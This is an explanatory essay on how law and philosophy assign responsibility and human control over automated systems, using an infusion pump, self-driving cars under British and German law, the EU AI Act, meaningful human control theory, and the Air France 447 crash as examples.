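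If this rule applied to the infusion pump, the hospital would probably be its keeper. French courts do not normally treat employees as keepers of the equipment they use on their employer's orders, so the nurse would not be liable as keeper. (In reality, separate rules cover French hospitals, and a 1985 statute covers most road accidents.) Who has "direction and control" is less obvious when a machine's behaviour depends on its maker's software. French judges faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when oxygen cylinders exploded during delivery, and began to distinguish the keeper of a thing's behaviour, who handles it, from the keeper of its structure, who is responsible for what happens inside it. By that reasoning, a manufacturer might remain the keeper of the pump's software after selling the pump. Today a victim would more often sue the manufacturer under product liability law.

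### The overseer

Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act add a role for people who check what a machine decides. The articles apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers.

Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must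 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, such as the bank or employer that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk.

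These duties come closer than the older roles to the engineers' principle that responsibility should match authority and ability. A driver must make sure he is fit to drive, whereas an overseer is entitled to a system that someone can oversee and an employer who has prepared her for the work. However, the articles don't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum time for each. A bank could train its loan officers well and give them full authority to overrule the software, but still assign them two hundred applications a day.

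The duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law), has been in force since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can usually demand that a human review the decision.

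The word "solely" appeared to leave a loophole. If a bank employee signs every refusal, the decision is arguably not solely automated, even if the employee signs whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of this problem in December 2023. A woman in Germany had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied the lender with a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and maintained that the lender made the decision.

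The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had referred the case found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The customer would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

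The court moved towards the engineering view by looking at who had influenced the outcome, even though the bank, not SCHUFA, had the formal power to decide. Douer and Meyer would also have given the bank's staff a low share of control, because the staff had little influence on the outcome. The court did not set a threshold, so it is uncertain how often a bank must depart from the scores before it stops drawing "strongly" on them.

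### The user-in-charge in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new role, the "user-in-charge", for the person behind the wheel of a car that is driving itself. A person has this role if the government has authorised the car's self-driving feature, the feature is on, and the person is in the car and in a position to control it but is not doing so.

The Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver for the purposes of other laws, except that the user does not commit an offence because of the way the car drives, such as when it speeds or jumps a red light. This immunity does not cover being drunk or having no licence, because those offences concern the user's condition or qualifications.

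A company is responsible for the driving instead. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which must keep the car driving safely and legally throughout its life. The entity must be of good repute, competent and able to afford the penalties. Regulators will be able to fine the entity or withdraw the car's authorisation. If a car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator will oversee the journey.

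The handover is the most delicate part of the arrangement. Suppose a commuter turns on a motorway feature and watches a film on the car's built-in screen. The Department expects to allow this, but she must stay awake and in the driving seat, and may not use her phone. The car then approaches roadworks it can't handle and issues a "transition demand", requiring her to take control within a set time. Her legal position changes as follows.

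| Stage | Who is driving in fact | The commuter's position |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is off | The commuter | She is the driver and answers for her driving |
| The feature is on | The car | She is the user-in-charge and has immunity for the way the car drives |
| The car has issued a transition demand and the time is running | The car | She still has immunity |
| The time has run out and she has not responded | The car, which must deal safely with her failure to respond | She has lost her immunity, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the situation |
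| She has taken over | The commuter | She is the driver again, but has immunity for an offence that results from the car's earlier actions and not also from careless driving of her own |

The rule in the last row protects people whose car gets into trouble and then hands over control. If the car enters a bend much too fast and the commuter takes the wheel just before it crosses into the next lane, she commits no offence as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in that situation.

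The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chose to leave the car there. The user loses the immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car so that the feature works where the government has not authorised it.

California's committee warned that immunity from liability discourages people from taking care. That is a reasonable fear in general, but a commuter who is lawfully watching a film can do little to make the car drive better. The threat of penalties is more useful against the self-driving entity, which can do a great deal to improve the driving. The immunity also covers only offences, not compensation. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

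Someone who claims the immunity in a criminal court must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time. She must also prove that no transition demand had run out, unless her defence is that the car mishandled her failure to respond. She could hardly prove either without the car's records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an update for insurers, also expects claims to depend on data about whether the system or the human was in control. A commuter who is sure she heard no alarm may therefore need her car's manufacturer to produce the evidence.

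No driver in Britain can use the immunity yet, as the government is bringing the Act into force in stages. Digital Policy Alert reports in *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* that since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered the software that drives it. It also reports that the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system in the second half of 2027. Parliament must first approve the safety standard for self-driving cars. The technology trade association techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, expects the remaining consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year.

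### The German driver's duty to stay ready

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has treated a person who turns on a highly or fully automated driving function as the driver, even while that person is not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over at any time.

The driver must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when they notice, or ought to notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function no longer exist. For example, a driver might be expected to look up from a film if the car kept braking for no reason or everyone nearby was sounding their horns.

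The British Act's exceptions to the immunity include no equivalent of this second duty. If the car fails to detect the roadworks and never issues a transition demand, the British commuter keeps her immunity, but a German driver in the same situation might not be protected.

The German rule keeps a person as a backup for the most worrying kind of failure, in which the system does not detect that it is failing. But a driver who is allowed to look away can't be sure what she will later be blamed for missing. Under the British rule, she knows exactly when her duty to take over begins, but the rule depends heavily on the car's ability to detect when it is reaching its limits. The government is supposed to check this ability before authorising the car.

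This uncertainty affects German victims less than drivers, because the vehicle's registered keeper must generally compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault, and must carry insurance for that purpose. The car must also record when control passes between driver and system, and when the system prompts the driver to take over. Since 2021, German law has also allowed driverless cars in approved areas, under a "technical supervisor" who can work remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the car constantly but must be able to switch it off and to approve manoeuvres the car proposes.

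### Direct and indirect control

Firlej and Taeihagh offer a useful way of comparing such rules. They studied American policy on weapons and vehicles, and distinguished two things that governments mean by human control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person while it is working, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which they establish mainly through design and testing. (This is narrower than indirect control in Flemisch and colleagues' sense, which covers any influence exercised beforehand.)

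The US Department of Defense relied largely on indirect control in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. The directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than "human control", a phrase American officials thought could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. It also required rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests. It kept some direct control by requiring that a weapon unable to complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions stop or request further instructions from the operator.

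In 2018 the US Department of Transportation stopped assuming that an automated vehicle needs a human driver. Some states disagreed and required a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take over.

Under the British Act, the kind of control can change during a single journey. While the feature is on, the public relies on indirect control, because the government has tested the car and made a company answerable for it. After a transition demand, the commuter has to provide direct control. Article 34 bis lets countries rely on indirect control alone. The EU's AI Act requires both kinds for high-risk systems, which must meet standards of accuracy and robustness and allow a person to intervene.

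Direct and indirect control can fail separately. A hospital that buys a thoroughly tested pump has good indirect control even if the night nurse is too busy to watch it. A "stop" button on an untested pump gives direct control only if a nurse is there to press it. Lawmakers who add a human overseer to make up for weak testing are therefore taking a risk they may not have measured.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

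The duties attached to all these roles would be weaker if the people who held them could argue in their defence that the machine had acted autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out that defence in civil lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that is alleged to have harmed someone. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*.

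If the pump accident happened in California, the manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that its software chose the dose without human involvement. Neither could the hospital or the nurse, since both used the software.

However, the bill does not make any of them liable. The patient still has to prove his whole case, which in a negligence suit includes showing that the defendant did something wrong. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how far other people were at fault. For example, the manufacturer could point out that the technician entered the wrong weight, or the nurse that the hospital had left her with too many patients.

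The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet had opposed an earlier version. They feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to foreseeability or to someone else's fault. The Senate then amended the bill in September 2025, and the California Legislature (2025) described the change as clarifying the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final text expressly preserves the kinds of evidence that the two groups were worried about losing.

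The bill may not change much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the argument the bill forbids, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt as an example. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, called it "a small step" that would not make anyone's case easier to prove. A manufacturer that may not argue "the AI did it by itself" may still make much the same point by arguing "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do this", which sounds more plausible the more freely the system chooses its own actions. The bill's main use is probably to stop companies from treating their software as a separate culprit, as Air Canada did. Courts still have to decide which of the people and companies involved should pay.

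### When a role outlasts the ability to fill it

A role lasts until the law ends it, which can be long after a person loses the ability to fill it, and sometimes lawmakers intend this. If the British commuter climbs into the back seat while the car is driving itself, she can no longer control it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still treats her as the user-in-charge until someone else takes on that role or takes control of the car, or the self-driving feature is switched off. Otherwise she could escape her duties by making herself unable to perform them.

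Holding a person responsible is harder to justify when she has done nothing wrong. A commuter who stays in her seat and watches a film while the car drives itself is doing what the rules allow. When the alarm sounds, she has to stop thinking about the film, look at the road, work out what the cars around her are doing and decide how to steer. The law gives her a fixed time to do this, after which she is responsible whether or not she has finished.

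The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for her to prepare and take control, but does not specify its length. The Department for Transport describes ten seconds, the minimum in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, as the international benchmark in practice. A newer draft regulation sets no minimum and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own figure. In late 2025, more than a year after Parliament passed the Act, the Department was still asking the public for evidence on whether drivers can safely resume control after turning their attention to something else. It also asked whether users-in-charge should have special training, and whether the law should set a minimum length for the warning.

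If the car gives the commuter ten seconds to take over, as its log will show, but she needs fifteen to understand what is happening around her, she can be prosecuted for how the car is driven during the five seconds when she is not yet able to drive it.

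## The view that control means responding to human reasons

Many philosophers would object that the commuter does not deserve blame for what her car does in those five seconds, before she can understand it and respond. Defenders of meaningful human control hold that being in control depends on how a system's behaviour relates to people's reasons for wanting it to do one thing rather than another. On this view, if those reasons make no difference to what the system does, nobody is in control of it, even if it has manual controls.

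### From weapons to a general theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a campaign about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. From 2013 the British group Article 36 published papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over each attack. In *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) find two ideas behind the phrase. One is that machines should not use force without any human control. The other is that some kinds of human control are not good enough, such as an operator pressing "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation.

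Many governments preferred the phrase to a ban. It let them keep some automated functions in weapons as long as people could control them, and diplomats without technical training could understand it. Governments could also avoid the old dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. The United Nations talks on these weapons had not finished by early October 2026, and a review conference was due that November.

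The phrase "meaningful human control" was popular partly because it was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules from it without a theory of what it meant. Some scholars insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another scholar, Mark Roorda, thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Both sides claimed to be preserving human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory that could settle such disputes and would also apply to cars and medical robots, which can kill people too.

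This view starts from work in the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person controls an action if the process that leads to it meets two conditions. The process must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would often enough lead the person to do so. It must also be the person's own, and not the result of brainwashing, for example. Suppose a man with a severe fear of open spaces sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but he can't. His own fear keeps him indoors, yet he lacks control because even a very good reason doesn't change what he does.

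Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account from a single mind to a person acting through a machine. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions and called them tracking and tracing. If a doctor treats a patient with a pump, the pump is part of the process that leads to the dose, and the whole process has to meet both conditions.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because it would have shown a different reading if the room had been warmer. Whether a system tracks something therefore depends on what it would have done in other circumstances.

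A good record is not enough for this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Pump software could make a similar mistake. If most patients in its training data had trouble at night, it might learn to cut the dose at ten o'clock. This would help many patients, but not a patient whose breathing slowed at noon.

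The pump must register the relevant facts, such as slow breathing, and respond to them as the relevant people would want. If a patient is dying, and he and his doctors now care more about his comfort than about keeping him alert, the dose should change even if his breathing has not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfection. They accept that software may work with probabilities, and they leave it to people to set a reasonable standard of reliability for each use.

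Tracking is quite different from the human share that the engineers measure. That share is highest for the nurse who tosses a coin, even though her doses respond to no reason. A nurse with a tiny share may still have plenty of control in the philosophers' sense if the software already does what she would want.

Designers can also improve tracking by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road where cyclists have a separate lane.

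### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. With a complex system, the person responsible may be somebody other than the operator. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this. If they did their work badly, he may not be to blame for a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers must not make such checks impossible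 or needlessly hard for users.

Nobody meets this condition just by holding a position. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous drone, including the weapon's accuracy, whether civilians may be nearby, whether the general's staff could switch the drone off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge all this merely because a procedure requires it. They also worry that people who rely heavily on computers may stop feeling responsible for the results. So although they agree with Roorda that nobody has to approve each attack, they disagree that existing procedures are enough.

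### A pump that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose the pump responds well to the breathing and pain of every patient now on the ward. Its engineers know the oxygen sensor misreads cold fingers, but they assume that nurses will watch for this. The nurses know they will have to answer for a bad dose, but nobody has told them about the misreadings. The pump passes the tracking test on this ward, but it fails the tracing test because no single person both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example, in which programmers know a weapon's limits and leave the responsibility to commanders, who overestimate the weapon. If the weapon then harms someone, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody meets the usual conditions of responsibility for the harm.

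An old pump that runs at a fixed rate can pass the tracing test but fail the tracking test. It passes the first because the hospital's chief pharmacist knows that it can't sense breathing and accepts that she is answerable for having put it on the ward. It fails the second because it wouldn't lower the dose if the patient's breathing slowed, as she would want.

A third pump runs all night with no nurse in the room, and nobody touches it until morning. A doctor who understands the pump, and knows that she will be held responsible for it, has chosen a suitable patient and set the target and limits. The pump lowers the dose if the patient's breathing slows and alerts staff if its readings become implausible. It can pass both tests because control in this sense does not require a person to be close to the action in space or time. A nurse who accepts every proposal without knowing the reason for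 it is in the loop, but her presence does not help a pump pass either test.

The theory also explains what went wrong for the night nurse who thought that a proposal would lapse if she left it unanswered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much. The gauge tracks the fuel well for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't. The day nurse knew that the pump would carry out an unanswered proposal. The night nurse did not, so her objection to the higher dose had no effect on the pump. The change of shift weakened human control although nothing in the machine changed.

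### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't install "tracking" as a component, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that designers can work towards. The paper illustrates them with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews, but they can apply equally to the pump.

| Property | What it requires | What it could mean for the pump |
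|---|---|---|
| A moral operating domain | Designers state where the system can work and where it ought to be used, and keep it within those limits | It treats adults after surgery, and nobody uses it to keep a troublesome patient quiet |
| Compatible representations | People and software have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's limits | The nurse knows how the software will treat an unanswered proposal |
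| Ability and authority | The people responsible can influence what the system does | The nurse has the time, information and permission to reject a dose |
| Links to responsible people | People know when they are making a decision for which they are responsible, and others can later find the decisions behind an outcome | The pump warns the day nurse about the effect of the switch and records who used it |

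The third property is the engineers' principle that responsibility should match authority and ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but only approves the software's recommendations. They say the fourth property may be stricter than the original tracing condition. They count tracing as lost if nobody can afterwards identify the decision that led to the harm, even if everyone involved decided carefully.

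They believe a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short.

### Calvert's framework

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, was concerned that people in different fields interpreted the idea differently. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) sets out nine principles and a general map of who can influence an autonomous system. The machine, its user and perhaps a remote supervisor are at the centre. The designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the place where the machine works are around them. Regulators, governments and the wider public are furthest out.

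A hospital that applied this to its pump would first list everyone on the map. It would then ask what the people closest to the pump can do, and how those further away influence it. Next it would follow the chain of control from each person to the pump and check that the person knows enough to do their part. Finally it would ask how the pump's design takes account of what these people want.

Two of the principles address what the original conditions left largely implicit. One is redundancy, meaning that a second person or system can step in when control fails. The other is updating, which can happen when a nurse gains control through experience, software improves by learning, or a manufacturer or regulator orders a redesign or more training. A hospital that followed the updating principle would have had to consider how the night shift would learn about the new setting.

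Calvert illustrates the method with software that helps diagnose patients. The hospital would have to specify whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible for a diagnosis. It would require a doctor to review each diagnosis before treatment, and the software would alert the doctor when its confidence was low. The hospital would then revise these arrangements with doctors, regulators and patient groups.

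Calvert admits that tracking is harder to fit into the framework than tracing, because someone has to define and check the relevant human reasons separately for each system. So the framework is more useful for working out whom to consult about the pump than for judging whether its doses respond well enough to what those people want.

### A test with 24 drivers

Most of this literature is argument, and researchers have only recently begun to test the ideas on people using a machine. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared shared and traded steering in a driving simulator. Abbink, a member of the team, had earlier complained that researchers mostly compared shared control with manual control.

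The 24 participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorized steering wheel. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour, and the drivers controlled only the steering. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. Each driver did one run with manual steering and eight with automation, four in each mode. Each run lasted less than two minutes.

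In the shared mode, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the traded mode, the automation steered until the driver applied a torque (twisting force) of more than 0.2 newton-metres, roughly what a 100-gram weight would produce if hung from the side of the wheel. The automation then stopped steering entirely, and began to take over again gradually once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

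In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist, as if it had failed to detect him. It gave no warning and would hit him unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that the system was unfinished and that they would have to step in when it behaved unsafely.

The team recorded how fast drivers reacted, how close in time they came to a collision, how hard they steered and how often they took over. They also measured conflict, meaning how strongly driver and automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

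| Measure | Shared steering compared with traded steering |
|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer, so less dangerous |
| Hardest steering | Gentler |
| Takeovers | More |
| Conflict, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the automation's path | No clear difference |
| Ratings for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust | Higher, in an exploratory analysis |
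| Ratings for feeling understood and feeling responsible | No clear difference |

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look because the team measured the two modes differently. In the traded mode, they counted a takeover each time the driver's torque passed the threshold, but in the shared mode they counted one each time driver and automation began to push against each other. They also timed the driver's reaction from different signals. Time to collision is a better guide because they calculated it the same way in both modes. It also favoured shared steering, but only by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with about one and a third for reaction time.

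George and colleagues had also predicted fifteen links between what drivers did and how they rated the car, and the data confirmed one. The more conflict there was at the wheel, the less drivers felt that the car had understood them. Contrary to the team's prediction, drivers tended to report more control when they had reacted later. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They also report a tentative link in the traded mode between time to collision and feeling understood, but they describe it as positive and print a negative slope, so its direction is unclear.

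The confirmed link casts doubt on measuring tracking by asking drivers. The automation followed a path recorded in advance, which did not change to suit anyone's intentions, yet drivers could feel that the car understood them as long as the wheel did not resist them. A manufacturer could therefore raise such ratings by reducing the wheel's resistance, without making the automation respond any better to what drivers want. George and colleagues acknowledge that feeling in control does not prove that a person has control. Drivers also felt fairly responsible in both modes. The researchers think that being told of their responsibility beforehand was enough to make drivers accept it, but this does not show that they were able to fulfil it.

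The researchers present the results as a trial of their method because the group was small and similar in age and background, and nobody was in real danger. The drivers also experienced a failure in every automated run, so they had good reason to stay alert. People whose car has steered well for months may be less watchful.

### Whose reasons count?

The people around the pump may want conflicting things from it. The manufacturer may prefer low doses, because an overdose could lead to a lawsuit. The hospital may want fewer alarms because it is short of nurses. The patient may want less pain, even at some risk.

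Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that no general rule can settle whose reasons a system should track, because the answer depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances. An automated car, for example, should always obey the traffic laws and sometimes follow unwritten customs of the road, but probably not one driver's peculiar reading of them. This is sensible, but it means that people have to agree on whose reasons count before they can apply the tracking test. Otherwise, two inspectors could agree on every fact about the pump and still disagree about whether it passes.

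It is also somewhat unclear what makes a reason relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions, since it does what she wants and she understands what she is doing. Yet they define tracking as responding to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, which you might expect to include the lives of civilians. A pump that a hospital has set to save money at its patients' expense meets the tracking condition if the relevant reasons are those of whoever is in charge, but not if they are the reasons that ought to matter.

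They reply that a system can be under human control and still do wrong. This works well for assigning blame, since the commander is guilty precisely because she was in control. It is less reassuring to a patient, who might take "under meaningful human control" to mean that the pump is safe. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept this limit and treat meaningful human control as only one of the aims designers need.

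They suggest that designers use interviews and workshops to find out what different people want, and record the results before releasing the system. Calvert draws on earlier work that sorts reasons by how close the people who hold them are to the machine. People further away, such as lawmakers, supply general aims and values, while the user supplies reasons for particular actions. This helps when a driver in a hurry wants to break the speed limit, because it shows that the driver's reason for speeding and the lawmakers' reason for the limit come from different levels. But neither method can determine whether the patient's wish for relief should outweigh the manufacturer's caution.

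### Could a regulator use the tests?

A regulator has to be able to refuse a product and explain why. If nobody at the manufacturer or the hospital can explain when the pump stops detecting slow breathing, the pump clearly fails the tracing test. A regulator could test tracking in a simulation by changing one fact at a time, such as the patient's breathing or the position of the sensor, and checking whether the dose responds as it should.

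Most products would fall in between. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that the properties they propose are matters of degree and that the limits of the moral operating domain will remain blurred. They say that deciding how much of each property is enough generally requires a detailed study of the particular case. A manufacturer whose pump was refused could reasonably ask what standard it had missed, and the regulator could not find one in the theory.

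Critics have often called meaningful human control vague, and some prefer an alternative. Calvert recounts that the engineer Mary Cummings has argued for "meaningful human certification", because people make mistakes and machines do some tasks better. Independent testing and certification would establish which tasks a machine may take on. Calvert replies that a certifier is also a person with a role in the chain of control, so certification is already part of meaningful human control. He considers the idea's breadth a strength. He also points to work on measuring such control, including a method he helped develop that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exercise it.

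The scoring method is a better answer to the critics than the appeal to breadth. If every sensible safeguard counts as part of meaningful human control, the phrase does little to help a regulator choose between them. But the method covers tracing, not tracking, and Calvert expects such measurements to be specific to each field. For now, a regulator would do better to use the theory to decide what to ask about and then set the standards itself. The regulator could specify how quickly the pump must cut the dose when breathing slows, how often it may fail to do so in tests, and who must have training before using it.

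Even then, the original tracing condition requires only one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. That person could be an engineer at the manufacturer, even if the hospital disciplines the night nurse.

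## The view that human oversight often leaves blame without control

If the hospital disciplines the night nurse over a dose she did not want, critics of human oversight will recognise the pattern. She had a screen and a "stop" button, and watching the pump was her job, so her failure is easy to describe in an accident report. The engineer who designed the thirty-second countdown had more influence on the dose, but he is much harder to connect with the injury. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

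### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In an Airbus, the pilot's stick sends instructions to computers, which move the control surfaces. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and the computers normally override any instruction that would cause this. If the computers lose information they need, they switch to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection.

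According to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, the trouble began when ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the plane went into alternate law. The crew did not connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that failure. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back his stick, which raised the nose, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it.

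Elish describes two design features that made recovery harder. The sticks gave neither pilot any feel of what the other was doing, so at one point one man pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew it. Later the angle of the wings became so extreme that the computers rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the water about four and a half minutes after the sensors iced over.

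Elish accepts that the pilots made the fatal mistakes and had enough information to avoid them, but she argues that other people had left them badly placed to use that information. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying, and skills fade without practice. Yet American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story led with their "total loss of cognitive control", and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

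Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how pilot and automation work together. If an accident arises from that interaction, only the pilot can officially have failed. The guidance she cites is for small aeroplanes, not airliners, so it supports her point about flight 447 only by analogy.

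Seventeen years after the crash, a French court reached a very different judgment from the early headlines. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and not properly informed crews about it, and that Air France had not trained its pilots to handle it. The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it was not convinced that their mistakes had caused the crash. The appeal court said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions.

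Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. Both said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty verdict* (2026), so the convictions may not stand. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) confirms that the company will take the case to France's highest court.

The ruling shows that an operator does not always keep the blame, but it doesn't refute Elish. She was writing about public blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. She also expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely reported accident, before anyone has investigated it thoroughly.

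Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong had been patients' reports of pain. Elish's account of when operators escape blame is plausible, but it rests on a few cases she chose herself and needs testing on others.

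### Green's case against oversight rules

Critics' concerns extend beyond blame after an accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used by governments. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them depend on people being able to oversee the software, and that the evidence suggests they usually can't.

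If he is right, an oversight rule may be worse than having no rule. Suppose a benefits office buys fraud-detection software that wrongly flags many families with irregular incomes. When campaigners object, the office can reply that a caseworker reviews every flag, which makes the purchase look responsible even if each caseworker has two minutes per family. When the errors come to light, the vendor can blame the office, which made the decisions, and the office can blame the caseworker. Without the caseworker, the office would have had to defend the software itself.

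Research by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova suggests that people use automated decisions more when a human is in the loop, although the human may make those decisions less accurate (cited in Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, 2025).

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using the software, the benefits office would have to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all and provide evidence that its caseworkers can catch the errors it expects them to catch. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the office could go ahead only with democratic approval.

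The proposal would slow down useful systems as well as bad ones, and a trial with alert volunteers might not show much about how tired caseworkers would perform. But the office is much better placed than a wrongly accused family to find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The proposal would be harder to apply to a private hospital, which has no voters to approve its pump, though a regulator could demand the same evidence.

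### What is the person there to do?

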